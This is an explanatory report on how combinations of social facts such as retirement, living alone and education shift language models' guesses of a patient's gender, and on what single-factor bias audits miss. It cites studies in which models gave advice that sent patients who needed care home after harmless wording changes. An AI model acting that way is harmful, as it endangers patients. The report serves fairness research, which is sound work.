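# How combinations of social factors shift a model's predictions about protected attributes, and what single-factor audits miss

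## Social determinants, protected attributes and single-factor audits

A language model can guess a person's gender from text that doesn't state it. Given a note about someone who has retired, lives alone and left school at fourteen, it may assign a higher probability to "man", and this may affect what it writes next. Researchers are exploring language models as an aid to medical diagnosis, where such notes are routine, and many countries restrict unequal treatment by gender. It is therefore useful to know which facts shift the guess and by how much.

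Most tests examine one social factor at a time. Real records contain several, and measuring their effects separately does not show how the combination changes a model's predictions. Whether the separate effects understate the combined effect is partly an empirical question and partly one of arithmetic.

### Social determinants of health

The World Health Organization's *Social determinants of health* (2025) defines social determinants as "the conditions in which people are born, grow, work, live and age", along with the wider forces that shape daily life, such as economic policy and social norms. Typical examples are schooling, food, housing and working conditions. Healthy People 2030, a US health department initiative, sorts them into five domains: economic stability, education, health care, neighbourhood, and social and community context. *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on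 Health Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit* (Yang, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) uses these domains and also separates personal determinants, such as income or level of education, from those of a place, such as the local unemployment rate. The personal ones matter most for guesses about gender, because they are what a note about an individual usually contains.

This section uses living alone, employment status and education as running examples. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues, 2026) tests models' guesses about gender using French hospital records that cover all three. The records list patients as living alone or with others, and as working, retired, studying, unemployed or other. Education is recorded in the note's original wording. The records also cover smoking, drinking, drug use and exercise, which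 are habits more than conditions, but Ngo and colleagues count them as social determinants and this report does the same. They also count gender, which makes sense in public health because gender affects health much as income does. This report keeps gender separate from the other factors because it is what the model has to guess.

### Protected attributes

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment, and the list varies by country. The United Kingdom's *Equality Act 2010* names nine: sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, and pregnancy and maternity. Living alone, employment status and education are not on the list, so the list alone does not stop a British employer from turning someone down for lacking a degree. But the Act also forbids rules that look neutral but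 put people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A rule about retired people could therefore be unlawful because it mostly affects older people.

Some social determinants are protected attributes in their own right in France but not in Britain. A leaflet from the French rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits' *Dites non aux discriminations* (2021), lists sex, gender identity, family situation and place of residence among its examples of prohibited grounds. In 2016 the French legislature added a twenty-first ground, particular vulnerability resulting from a person's economic situation, but the ombudsman's research report *Particulière vulnérabilité économique* (2023) found that hardly anyone invokes it.

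Predicting a protected attribute does not by itself break any of these rules. According to the French leaflet, discrimination requires less favourable treatment, on a prohibited ground, in a field that the law covers, such as employment or housing. Direct discrimination in Britain also requires less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic. A model that predicts that a retired patient is a man has not yet treated anyone less favourably. The prediction matters because a later output, such as a diagnosis or a ranking of applicants, may depend on it.

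### Guessing gender and being told it

Inference experiments and treatment experiments look alike but answer different questions. In an inference experiment, the researcher gives the model social facts about a person, withholds the person's gender and records which gender the model guesses. In a treatment experiment, the researcher varies the stated gender and records what else changes, such as the salary the model suggests, the diagnosis it offers or the traits it ascribes to the person.

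Ngo and colleagues ran an experiment on inference, which includes guessing a person's gender. Much of the evidence on combinations comes from experiments on how models treat different groups. In *LLM GerryMandering*, for example, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) built ten thousand fictional Indian personas, each with a stated gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, caste and religion, and had language models answer questionnaire items about them. Yang and colleagues also studied differences in treatment, by comparing how often models that predict death and readmission among intensive-care patients raised false alarms for each group.

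Results about how a model treats people do not automatically apply to how it guesses their attributes. A model might guess "woman" from the word "nurse" almost every time and still give male and female nurses identical advice. Another might answer "uncertain" whenever someone asks it to guess a person's gender, yet rate a woman as more anxious than a man with the same history. A treatment result can establish that language models sometimes combine facts in a certain way, but it is only indirect evidence about whether they do so when guessing gender.

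### Probability, odds and the odds ratio

Suppose a model reads notes on 100 retired people and 100 others, and guesses "male" for 60 of the retired people and 43 of the others.

| | Guessed male | Any other answer | Probability of "male" | Odds of "male" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 60/40 = 1.50 | 0.41 |
| Not retired | 43 | 57 | 0.43 | 43/57 ≈ 0.75 | −0.28 |

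The probability p is the share of guesses that are "male". The odds are p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1. The odds ratio divides one row's odds by the other's, here 1.50 by 0.754, which gives about 2. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the model guesses "male" equally often in both groups. The figures are invented, but the resulting odds ratio is within the range of 1.31 to 2.95 that Ngo and colleagues report between retirement and a male guess.

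With an odds ratio of 2, retired people are 1.4 times as likely to get a "male" guess, not twice as likely, and the gap is 17 percentage points. The effect of an odds ratio on probability depends on the starting probability. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 10% to 18%, 50% to 67%, and 90% to 95%. Anyone who compares odds ratios across models should therefore also check each model's starting probability.

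Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at even chances and symmetrical around it, so 60 in 100 gives 0.41 and 40 in 100 gives −0.41. Taking logarithms turns an odds ratio into a difference, so a ratio of 2 becomes 0.41 − (−0.28) = 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Independent pieces of evidence add on this scale, so it is well suited to guesses that depend on several facts.

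The odds ratio for a given table is the same whichever variable is treated as the input, which helps to explain why people confuse inference with treatment. Suppose the notes cover 900 people who have not retired and 100 who have, and the model guesses "male" for 387 of the first group (43%) and 60 of the second (60%). Retired people then make up only 13% of the male guesses, 60 out of 447. The 60% and the 13% measure different things, but the odds ratio is about 2 whether it is calculated from the rows or the columns. A published odds ratio of 2 between "retired" and "male" therefore doesn't show which one the researcher fed in and which one the model produced, so readers need the description of the experiment to find out.

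The table also has no column for the patients' actual gender, so it shows which gender the model tends to predict but not whether those predictions are correct.

### What a single-factor audit does with the table

A single-factor audit reports the effect of each factor separately, not the effects of combinations. The auditor draws up the table above for retirement and similar tables for living alone and low education, then publishes an odds ratio from each. Each odds ratio measures a marginal effect, which is the difference one factor makes on average over whatever else varies in the data. The hundred retired people include some who live alone and some who do not, and both graduates and people who left school early, but the table does not separate these groups. If the retired people in the data live alone more often than the others do, part of the apparent effect of retirement may be due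 to living alone.

Rahul and colleagues observe that most audits of language models examine one identity at a time, and Ngo and colleagues criticize earlier studies of social determinants for the same reason. In health care, Yang and colleagues found in 2023 that most studies of fairness between groups had covered only age, gender and race.

Auditors have decent reasons to test one factor at a time, the most obvious being the amount of work that combinations require. The French records contain 13 determinants besides gender. Even if each were a plain yes or no, an audit would need 13 tables to cover them singly and 78 to cover the pairs, while the full set of combinations would have 8,192 cells, each containing the people who share one combination of values. Pairs alone can be a lot of work when attributes take many values. Rahul and colleagues had only six attributes but still had 738 pairs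 of values to test, after leaving out every pair with fewer than 50 personas.

Single-factor audits also need far less data. With 100 people in each row, the usual 95% confidence interval around the example's odds ratio runs from about 1.1 to 3.5. This is wide but excludes 1, so the auditor can say with some confidence that retirement shifts the guess. If the auditor wants the same figure only for people who live alone, and they are half of each row, the interval widens to 0.9 to 4.4 with identical proportions. It now includes 1, so the auditor can no longer say this with the same confidence, even though the model hasn't changed. Adding education would split the rows again.

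The results of a single-factor audit are also easy to read, because one number per factor fits on a chart that a hospital manager can understand at a glance. This format also matches statutes that list protected grounds one by one.

An auditor who has odds ratios for retirement, living alone and low education still does not know what the model predicts for a retired person with little schooling who lives alone, unless someone supplies a rule for combining them. Such combinations also matter outside AI. Yang and colleagues cite primary care research in which patients with more social risk factors were less likely to receive vaccinations or a mammogram, a pattern that looking at race or gender alone would not have revealed.

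### Crenshaw and the General Motors case

Lawyers encountered the gaps left by single-factor analysis before auditors did. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) argued that American antidiscrimination law worked within a "single-axis framework". Courts looked for either race or sex discrimination, and they tended to judge race discrimination by what happened to Black men and sex discrimination by what happened to white women, so the law could fail to protect Black women on either ground. Crenshaw called the way such disadvantages combine in one person intersectionality.

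One of the cases in the article is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976). Five Black women sued the carmaker over a seniority system that laid off the most recent recruits first. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a later recession. A federal district court in Missouri ruled against the plaintiffs. The company had hired women before 1964, all of them white, so the court saw no sex discrimination for the seniority system to prolong. It dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another race suit against the same employer. It would not consider the two together: the women could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". (In 1977 an appeals court upheld the outcome on the layoffs for a different reason, namely that federal law shielded neutral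 seniority systems even where they carried older discrimination forward.)

The court worried partly that recognising Black women as a class could lead to new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". Auditors who stop at 13 tables have much the same worry about the number of combinations. Crenshaw's article also describes a case against Hughes Helicopters in which small samples were a problem. The court there would not let a Black woman rely on statistics about all women, and the numbers for Black women alone were too small to prove anything, because two more promotions would have brought the number promoted up to what the court expected.

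Section 14 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010* would let a claimant rely on a combination of two characteristics without proving discrimination on each separately. *Why it is time to implement Section 14 of the Equality Act*, from the Institute for Employment Studies, gives the example of a Black woman who fares worse at work than both Black men and white women. The section was still not in force as of April 2026. The Labour government had promised stronger protection against dual discrimination but had not formally introduced the legislation by May 2026, according to Full Fact's *Is the government on course to introduce a new Race Equality Act?* (2026).

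Crenshaw argues that Black women sometimes experience discrimination much as white women do and sometimes much as Black men do. Often they experience both at once, which Crenshaw calls "double-discrimination", and sometimes they are discriminated against specifically as Black women, which is not the sum of the other two. Statistical interaction is narrower. It is roughly what remains of a combination's effect after adding up the separate effects, so it corresponds at best to discrimination against Black women as such. Double discrimination is also part of Crenshaw's theory, but because it can result from two biases adding together, it need not involve any interaction. Rahul and colleagues, who test for interaction, acknowledge this and call interaction "a working definition rather than the theory's own".

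Crenshaw was also writing about injury to people and what courts and political movements owed them, which an odds ratio doesn't measure. The cases also concern how people were treated: General Motors knew that the plaintiffs were Black women, whereas a model that guesses gender infers an unstated attribute from retirement and living arrangements.

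## What the French hospital-record study measured

The study by Ngo and colleagues comes closest to directly testing how social facts shift a model's guess about gender. They gave nine language models the social details of 958 hospital patients, with gendered wording removed, and asked each model to guess every patient's gender. The models received several facts about each patient at once, but the researchers analyzed the facts one at a time. The study is therefore a single-factor audit, though its data could also support an analysis of combinations.

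### From clinical notes to neutral records

The team started with 1,700 anonymised "social history" sections from clinical notes at a French university hospital. In these sections, doctors record how the patient lives. Each section came with labels for gender and 13 other determinants: living situation, marital status, children, employment status, occupation, tobacco, alcohol, drugs, housing, education, physical activity, income and origin. The team kept the 958 sections that covered at least three determinants and included information on occupation. Men made up 52% of the patients in this subset.

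French makes it hard to hide someone's gender, because job titles and many adjectives change with it. A nurse is an "infirmier" if male and an "infirmière" if female. Ngo and colleagues therefore replaced sentences with lists of facts. One note described a married man who lived with his wife, had a grown-up son and daughter, had retired from running a factory and reportedly didn't drink. The note became seven entries: lives with others, married, has a home, has descendants, retired, no alcohol, and a last occupation in both forms, "Directeur d'usine/Directrice d'usine". The conversion lost some detail, such as when "three children" in another note became "yes".

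The conversion seems to have left one gender cue in the records. The entry labels are masculine, such as "Marié" for married, "Retraité" for retired, and "Veuf" (widower) for anyone widowed. French uses the masculine as its default, so a model may read these labels as neutral, but "Veuf: Oui" looks like a description of a man. Some of the male guesses, including those for retired people, may therefore come from grammar rather than stereotypes. Grammar can't explain every guess, though, because the label for students is also masculine and the models tended to guess that students were women.

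### The guessing task

The prompt asked the model to act as a French doctor, listed the determinants that might appear and asked for the patient's gender on a seven-point scale. The scale ran from 1 (female) through 4 (uncertain) to 7 (male), with "probably" and "possibly" in between, so each answer gave both the model's guess and its confidence. Ngo and colleagues used the same prompt and settings for every model, ran each model three times and averaged the results.

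Six of the models were general-purpose, with a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The other three were adapted for medicine: OpenBioLLM and Med42, which build on Llama, and HuatuoGPT, which builds on Qwen. The team chose these nine because hospitals can run them on their own machines without sending patient data elsewhere. The general-purpose models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results come from an older generation than the one a hospital could install in late 2026.

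### A score that mixes direction and confidence

Ngo and colleagues summarise each model's guesses in one signed error score. To calculate it, subtract 4 from every guess, square the differences, average them and take the square root. The result is the typical distance from "uncertain", with large distances counting for more. Then attach a plus sign if the guesses lean male on average and a minus sign if they lean female. (The paper takes the sign from the "Mean Absolute Error", but an absolute error is never negative, so presumably this means the ordinary average error.)

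The score has a serious weakness because it can exaggerate the average shift from neutral. Suppose a model guesses 6, 6 and 2 for three patients, where 4 is neutral. Each guess is two points from neutral, so the square root of the average squared distance is 2, and the sign is positive because two of the three guesses lean male. The score is therefore +2, but the average shift is only (2 + 2 − 2)/3, or 0.67. A model that guessed 6 for all three patients would also score +2, and changing one of the original 6s to a 2 would flip the score to −2.

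The reason is that the squared score equals the squared average shift plus the variance of the guesses. In the example, 4 = 0.44 + 3.56, so almost nine-tenths of the squared score comes from differences between the guesses and the rest from the average lean towards men. A high positive score shows that a model often picks a gender, but measuring how strongly it favours one gender requires the distribution of its guesses, which Ngo and colleagues plot separately.

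On all 958 records, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.25 and the larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 1.65. Ngo and colleagues describe the smaller model's result as a "confident and consistent bias toward masculine predictions", but the score alone shows only that the model was confident. Across the nine models, smaller versions were generally more confident than larger ones, and the medical versions scored slightly higher than the models they were built from. The two Mistral models differed more from each other than the Llama or Qwen pairs did. Repeat runs barely changed the scores, with standard deviations below 0.01.

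In a more revealing side experiment, the team gave four models the same 100 records in several formats, some with the gendered wording left in.

| Model | Full note | Extracted facts, gendered wording kept | Neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.51 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.48 | 2.35 | 1.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.34 | 2.35 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.88 | 1.85 | 0.96 |

In a full note, a phrase like "his wife" usually reveals the answer, so a score of 2.5 may only show that the model used that phrase. How far the score falls once such phrases are removed matters more. Both Qwen models mostly moved towards "uncertain", but the small Llama model hardly did, so it was almost as confident without the evidence as with it. The two Qwen models scored about the same on the neutral records, so in this sample a smaller model was not always more confident.

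### Can an accurate guess be a bias?

Ngo and colleagues treat a departure from 4 as a sign that the model may be relying on a stereotype. One could object that some departures are statistically justified. For example, if most retired manual workers at this hospital are men, "probably male" is a reasonable answer to the prompt.

The signed error score can't distinguish a model that is always right from one that always guesses male. If a model answered 7 for every man and 1 for every woman, every guess would be three points from neutral, and its answers would lean slightly male overall because 52% of the patients are men. It would score +3, the highest possible score. A model that answered 7 for every patient would also score +3.

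But the records include each patient's actual gender, so the team could test the objection by checking calibration, which means whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. An analyst would take all the patients a model rated 6 and calculate the percentage who are men. The rating, "probably male", would be fair if 85% were men but overconfident if only 55% were. The words on the scale don't correspond to exact percentages, so the analyst would have to choose some, but just checking whether the share of men rises with each point on the scale would be informative.

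The same could be done for individual facts by calculating each odds ratio twice, once with the guessed gender and once with the real one. If retirement had an odds ratio of 1.2 with actually being a man and 2.9 with a male guess, the model would be exaggerating a real pattern. If the two ratios matched, it would have learned the pattern correctly. Ngo and colleagues report only the odds ratios for guesses, so their results don't show whether the model exaggerates real patterns or has learned them correctly.

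Even good calibration would not make the guesses harmless. A model that predicts retired factory workers are men is right about most of them but wrong about the women, and it repeats this error for the same kind of woman each time. Calibration measures only whether the guesses are accurate, not whether a hospital should let them affect her care.

### Which facts went with which guess

Ngo and colleagues built two-by-two tables, like the retirement example in the previous section, to find out which facts were associated with the guesses. They counted a 5, 6 or 7 as a male guess and a 1, 2 or 3 as a female guess. A 4 counted as neither, so each fact had one table for male guesses and another for female guesses. They then applied Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a table at least this lopsided would be if the fact and the guess were unrelated.

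The last column below gives the study's odds ratios as probabilities, assuming the guess has a 50% chance for people without the fact.

| Fact in the record | Guess | Odds ratio across models | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired | Male | 1.31 to 2.95 | 57% to 75% |
| Tobacco or alcohol use | Male | 1.02 to 3.19 | 50% to 76% |
| "Workers" (manual jobs) | Male | 1.36 to 17.64 | 58% to 95% |
| Student | Female | above 5.84 | above 85% |
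| "Employees" (clerical, sales and service jobs) | Female | 1.58 to 7.97 | 61% to 89% |

The two occupational groups come from the French statistics office's classification, and their ranges cover most of the nine models. Most models also linked farm work with men and homemaking with women.

Occupation had some of the largest effects, but they varied a lot between models. An odds ratio of 17.64 makes a male guess close to certain, while one of 1.36 makes it only slightly more likely. The lowest odds ratio for tobacco and alcohol, 1.02, is indistinguishable from no effect in a sample of this size. The charts leave out odds ratios below 1 for readability, so links are easier to spot than exceptions.

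Some of the weaker links could be due to chance. Seven occupational groups (the six official ones plus homemakers), two kinds of guess and nine models make 126 tests. Ngo and colleagues used a threshold of 0.05 for each test, so about six would be significant by chance even if no model's guesses were related to occupation. This doesn't cast doubt on the large, repeated links, but it is a reason not to rely much on one marginal result from one model.

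Models with similar overall scores can also rely on different facts, which the scores alone don't reveal. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B had nearly the same score on the 100 neutral records, but being married or in a relationship was highly influential for Qwen2.5-7B and for no other model.

### Nine students and 100 records

Ngo and colleagues also gave the task to nine college-aged people at a French university, who rated 50 male and 50 female patients from the dataset. Five relied on stereotypes, and four mostly stayed neutral. Both the participants and the models associated manual work with men, and clerical work, service work and homemaking with women. They also associated retirement, past smoking or drinking, and being single or widowed with men, and living with others with women.

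The link between widowhood and men is odd, because most widowed people are women. The masculine label "Veuf" is a plausible explanation, if the students saw the same labels as the models, but other facts in the same records could also be responsible. Whatever the cause, the link is a reason not to assume that the guesses reflect the population.

Nine students can't represent French people in general, and Ngo and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration that their method also works on humans. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), a larger comparison, found less agreement, with 16 models only partly reproducing the pattern in human ratings. It covered physical descriptions, not social determinants, but it suggests that people's stereotypes are an unreliable guide to a model's.

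### An artificial question

Doctors seldom need a model to guess a patient's gender, since the file normally states it. Ngo and colleagues accept that their task is "artificial by design". This design lets them isolate the stereotype, but a model's behaviour in the test may have little to do with its behaviour in ordinary use.

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared artificial tests of gender and occupation with three realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. The middle-sized of three Llama 2 models looked least biased on all three artificial measures. On the realistic tasks, it was least biased in only two of nine comparisons, while picking a size at random would have averaged three. Results also differed among the realistic tasks, so even a realistic test may not reveal much about bias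 in a different use.

Lum and colleagues tested only seven models, all now old, but their result is a strong reason not to choose a hospital's model by its signed error score. The result matters less to someone who wants to know which facts a model associates with gender, because the artificial task measures those associations. Ngo and colleagues go further and suggest that such tests can help improve performance on medical tasks, but this is unproven because they don't measure performance on a medical task.

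The guess also depends on how the researcher asks for it. When Ngo and colleagues told models to ignore grammatical clues to gender, a Qwen model answered "uncertain" every time. A Llama model refused the instruction about 80% of the time, answered "uncertain" 15% of the time and answered "male" 5% of the time. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found similar sensitivity in 18 models. The researchers gave the models 212 questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, that contained no hint of who was asking, and told them to infer the author's gender, race and other attributes. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 almost always guessed, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most of the models that guessed a gender favoured "male". Adding an instruction to abstain when evidence was lacking nearly eliminated the guesses about gender and race.

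These differences didn't follow model size, and Panda and colleagues attributed them mainly to how developers had trained the models to behave. A low rate of guessing may therefore reflect this training more than an absence of associations. If so, an audit of gender guesses could find no problem in a recent model that rarely guesses, even though the associations still influenced its other answers.

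### From a guess to a decision

A model could also guess a patient's gender and then not use the guess. Ngo and colleagues illustrate this danger with a diagnosis task in which the input gave the patient's gender as male, yet the model listed menstrual problems among the possible diagnoses. This is a single example in which the gender was stated, not guessed. It shows that a model can contradict information in its input, but not that social facts caused the error or how often such errors happen.

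*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence about medical advice. The researchers altered patients' messages in ways that should not matter medically, for example by adding typos, extra spaces or exclamations such as "good heavens", and asked four models what the patient should do. Advice on whether to manage the problem at home changed about 7 percentage points more often than when the researchers repeated the original text, and about 13 points more often when they added colourful language. The changes were often harmful, with the models telling more patients who should have sought care to stay at home.

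In one part of the experiment, Gourabathina and colleagues removed the gender markers from the messages and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. They then compared the advice it gave to patients it guessed were men with the advice it gave to those it guessed were women. The gaps were similar to those between actual men and women. This makes it plausible that the guess influences the advice, but the same features of a message could produce both. For example, a message about chest pain from heavy lifting might lead a model to guess "male" and recommend an urgent referral without either causing the other.

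Panda and colleagues looked for a similar link in general question answering. They had three models answer each question once with no gender given, once for a man and once for a woman. The answers with no gender given were slightly closer in meaning to the version for the gender that the model had guessed. When GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed "male", the average distance was 0.93 to the version for a man and 0.96 to the version for a woman. All three models showed the same pattern, but a reader might not notice differences this small.

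The clearest evidence that a model's behaviour doesn't always match its inferences concerns race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, pay and legal problems. They signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement, and separately asked the models to infer it. Where inferred race had a statistically detectable effect, that effect was larger than the effect of signalled race. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, for example, inferred race was associated with a difference of $1,239 and signalled race with a difference of $238.

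But a model's inferences about race did not always correspond to changes in its advice. OLMo-2, a smaller open model, never inferred that a user was Black from African American English, yet the dialect changed its advice more than any other model's. GPT-5.2's inferences about race had no detectable effect on its health or legal advice. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that wording can change a model's answers independently of any measurable guess about who is writing. An audit of a model's gender guesses could likewise miss some effects of social facts on its decisions and flag other effects that don't change any decision.

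Researchers can test causation more directly by intervening inside the model. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) located the internal signals that carry gender in three open models and altered them. This changed the patient descriptions that the models wrote and some of their clinical predictions, such as a patient's risk of depression. The altered signals caused these changes, but the researchers set the signals themselves instead of letting the models infer gender from someone's job or living situation.

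A model that infers gender may not use it in a given task. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, swapped the stated gender in the care records of 617 older people in London and had models summarise both versions. Llama 3's summaries showed no gender differences on any measure, while those from Google's Gemma played down women's needs more often than men's. If changing the stated gender doesn't change a model's summary, an inferred gender probably won't either.

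The link between men and substance use also appears in a practical task, though not in every model. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked models to extract patients' drug use from American social-history notes. When the notes mentioned drinking but no drug use, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly reported drug use for 71% of the men and 54% of the women. A Qwen model of similar size made the error more often for women (68%) than for men (61%). An association found in one model's gender guesses is therefore weak evidence of how another model will handle patients' notes.

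### Whole records in, single facts out

Ngo and colleagues describe their results as "interactions" between gender and other determinants. In this report's terms, they are associations between one determinant and the model's guess. An interaction would exist if, for example, retirement shifted the log-odds of a male guess more for people who live alone than for people who don't. Detecting it requires a table or statistical model that includes both facts, and each Fisher test included only one.

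The odds ratio for retirement is a marginal effect, which correlated facts can distort. This is true even though no model made a prediction from retirement alone, since every record covered at least three determinants and included an occupation.

The study reports a range for retirement, and its 100-record comparison links living with others to guesses that a patient is female. It reports no result for the combination of being retired, living alone and having left school early. Education would also have to be sorted into categories before it could go into a yes-or-no table.

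The tests also miss some compound effects because of how they sort the guesses. Suppose a model rates retired patients 5 on average and retired patients who live alone 7. Living alone has moved the average rating from "possibly male" to "male", but both ratings count as male guesses, so the table would not show the change.

According to the paper's limitations section, the compound effect of combinations "may have an influence on the predictions" but is outside the study's scope. The discussion lists it as a priority for future work. The study therefore provides no evidence for or against the claim that combinations have larger effects than single-factor audits imply.

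An analyst could fill this gap without running the models again. Nine models, each run three times on 958 records, produced 25,866 guesses, and the team already knows which facts each record contained. The analyst could keep the full seven-point scale, estimate the effects of all the determinants together, and then test whether the combined effect of particular pairs differs from the sum of their separate effects. Some combinations would have too few patients for a useful estimate. The masculine labels would also remain, because removing them would require new runs. Since these are real patients' records, an outside analyst would presumably need the hospital's permission.

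Ngo and colleagues published the study in March 2026. *Étude des stéreotypes de genre dans les LLM*, which Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues wrote for a conference in Nantes that summer, repeats the study's abstract in French and English and adds no new results. No joint analysis of the records appears to have come out by early December 2026.

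## How several weak clues add up to a strong guess

Even without a joint analysis of the French records, we can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate what a combination of facts would do if none changed the effect of another. Even under that assumption, several facts that each shift a gender guess only slightly can together produce a confident one.

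### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule is simplest when written in odds. Let P(retired | man) stand for the probability that a note about a man describes him as retired. Then:

odds of "man" after reading "retired" = odds of "man" before × P(retired | man) / P(retired | woman)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If 30% of notes about men mention retirement and 20% of notes about women do, the ratio is 1.5. A mention of retirement then raises the odds that a note is about a man from 1 (even odds) to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. The arithmetic is the same whether the percentages come from real records or from associations a model learned in training.

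A likelihood ratio differs slightly from the odds ratio that audits publish. In the earlier example of 200 notes, the model guessed "male" for 103, so the average odds were 103/97, or 1.06. The odds were 1.50 for retired patients and 0.75 for the others. Dividing each by the average odds gives likelihood ratios of 1.41 and 0.71. The odds ratio is 1.41 divided by 0.71, or 2, because it compares retired patients with those who have not retired, rather than with everyone. An auditor who multiplies odds ratios should therefore start from the odds for someone with none of the facts, because starting from the average odds would overstate the result.

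### Three clues and a cut-off

Suppose a model starts from even odds and reads three facts about a patient, with these invented likelihood ratios in favour of "man":

| Clue | Likelihood ratio | Logarithm of the ratio | Probability of "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired | 1.5 | 0.41 | 60% |
| Lives alone | 2.0 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Left school early | 1.8 | 0.59 | 64% |
| All three | 5.4 | 1.69 | 84% |

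The ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. This is accumulation without interaction, because retirement multiplies the odds by 1.5 whether or not the patient lives alone.

Now suppose that hospital software fills in a missing gender field whenever the model is at least 75% sure. None of the three clues would trigger this alone, but together they would. Two can be enough, since living alone and leaving school early give 78%, while retirement and leaving school early stop at 73%. An auditor who tested each fact separately and recorded only whether the software filled in the field would find no effect at all. An auditor who published the three likelihood ratios would give readers what they need to work out the 84%, as long as the clues are independent in the sense explained below. (In percentage points the combination gains less than its parts, 34 against a total of 41, which is purely a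 matter of scale.)

The clues can be much weaker than these. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 raises a 50% probability to only 52%, and few auditors would worry about it. Thirteen such clues, one for each determinant in the French records, would raise the probability from 50% to 78%.

How far a clue moves a probability also depends on the starting odds. The blog post *What gives you away* describes an experiment on a small Llama model using a probe, a simple classifier that reads an attribute from a model's internal activity. For a neutral message, the probe put the probability that the user was male at 94%, or 2.75 in log-odds. "As a dad of three" raised it to 99.6% and "as a mum of three" lowered it to 50%. The two phrases had equal and opposite effects of about 2.75 in log-odds, although one moved the probability by 6 points and the other by 44. Even a phrase as plain as "mum of three" only brought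 the reading to even chances, so it would take another clue to tip it towards "female". The experimenter changed one feature at a time and did not test this. The strong male default may also come partly from the probe, because the model itself answered "male" only 78% of the time when asked directly after a neutral message.

A single clue can look harmless when an experiment records only the model's final answer. Tonneau and colleagues found that African American dialect led Llama-3.1 to identify a user as Black in 14.5% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 9.7%. Clues from an earlier conversation did so in under 2% of cases for every model. These percentages don't show how close a model was to giving a different answer, or what effect a second clue would have had.

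### When clues overlap

Multiplying separate ratios is valid only if the clues are independent given gender. This means that retired men are as likely to live alone as other men, and the same holds for women. The clues can still be correlated in the population as a whole, because both are more common among men.

American analysts rely on the same assumption when they estimate people's race from surnames and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes the usual method, which combines the two clues using Bayes' rule and in one version adds first names. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) explains that the method assumes, for example, that White people named Smith are no more likely than other White people to live in a particular place.

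*A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) gives two reasons to doubt this assumption. Relatives often live near each other, and groups within one racial category, such as Indian and Chinese Americans, have different surnames and cluster in different places. The violation can be small. In *ℓBISG* (2026), differences between counties explained at most 0.61% of the variation in names within a racial group. Even so, predictions for most groups were less precise where the violation was larger.

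A third factor is often the cause. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) gives the example of a woman who takes her husband's surname, which then reflects his race and not hers. Age could similarly affect gender guesses, because retired and widowed people both tend to be old. Suppose a hospital has 300 male and 300 female patients, and 200 of the men but 100 of the women are old. Of the old patients, 90% have retired and 40% are widowed, regardless of gender. Of the younger ones, 10% have retired and none are widowed.

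| | Men | Women | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired | 190 | 110 | 1.73 |
| Widowed | 80 | 40 | 2.00 |
| Retired and widowed | 72 | 36 | 2.00 |

Multiplying the separate ratios gives 3.45, or a 78% chance that a retired widowed patient is a man. The true figure is 67%. The estimate is too high because being retired and being widowed are each evidence for "man" only through their link to old age, so multiplying the ratios counts age twice. This error would push the estimate past the 75% cut-off for filling in the gender field.

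The correct formula conditions each clue on the ones already counted:

odds after both = odds before × P(retired | man) / P(retired | woman) × P(widowed | man, retired) / P(widowed | woman, retired)

Here the last fraction is 72/190 divided by 36/110, or 1.16, and 1.73 × 1.16 is 2. If you count widowhood first, it contributes the full factor of 2 and retirement contributes nothing. The total is the same in either order, but when clues overlap, each clue's share depends on the order, so there is no single answer to how much retirement adds to a guess.

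The value of a repeated clue depends on how much it overlaps with the others. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated this for reports that are each right 65% of the time. The first two columns below give their result for three agreeing reports from the same source, and the third shows it converted to a probability.

| Correlation between the reports' correctness | Worth, in independent reports | Probability from even odds |
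|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% |

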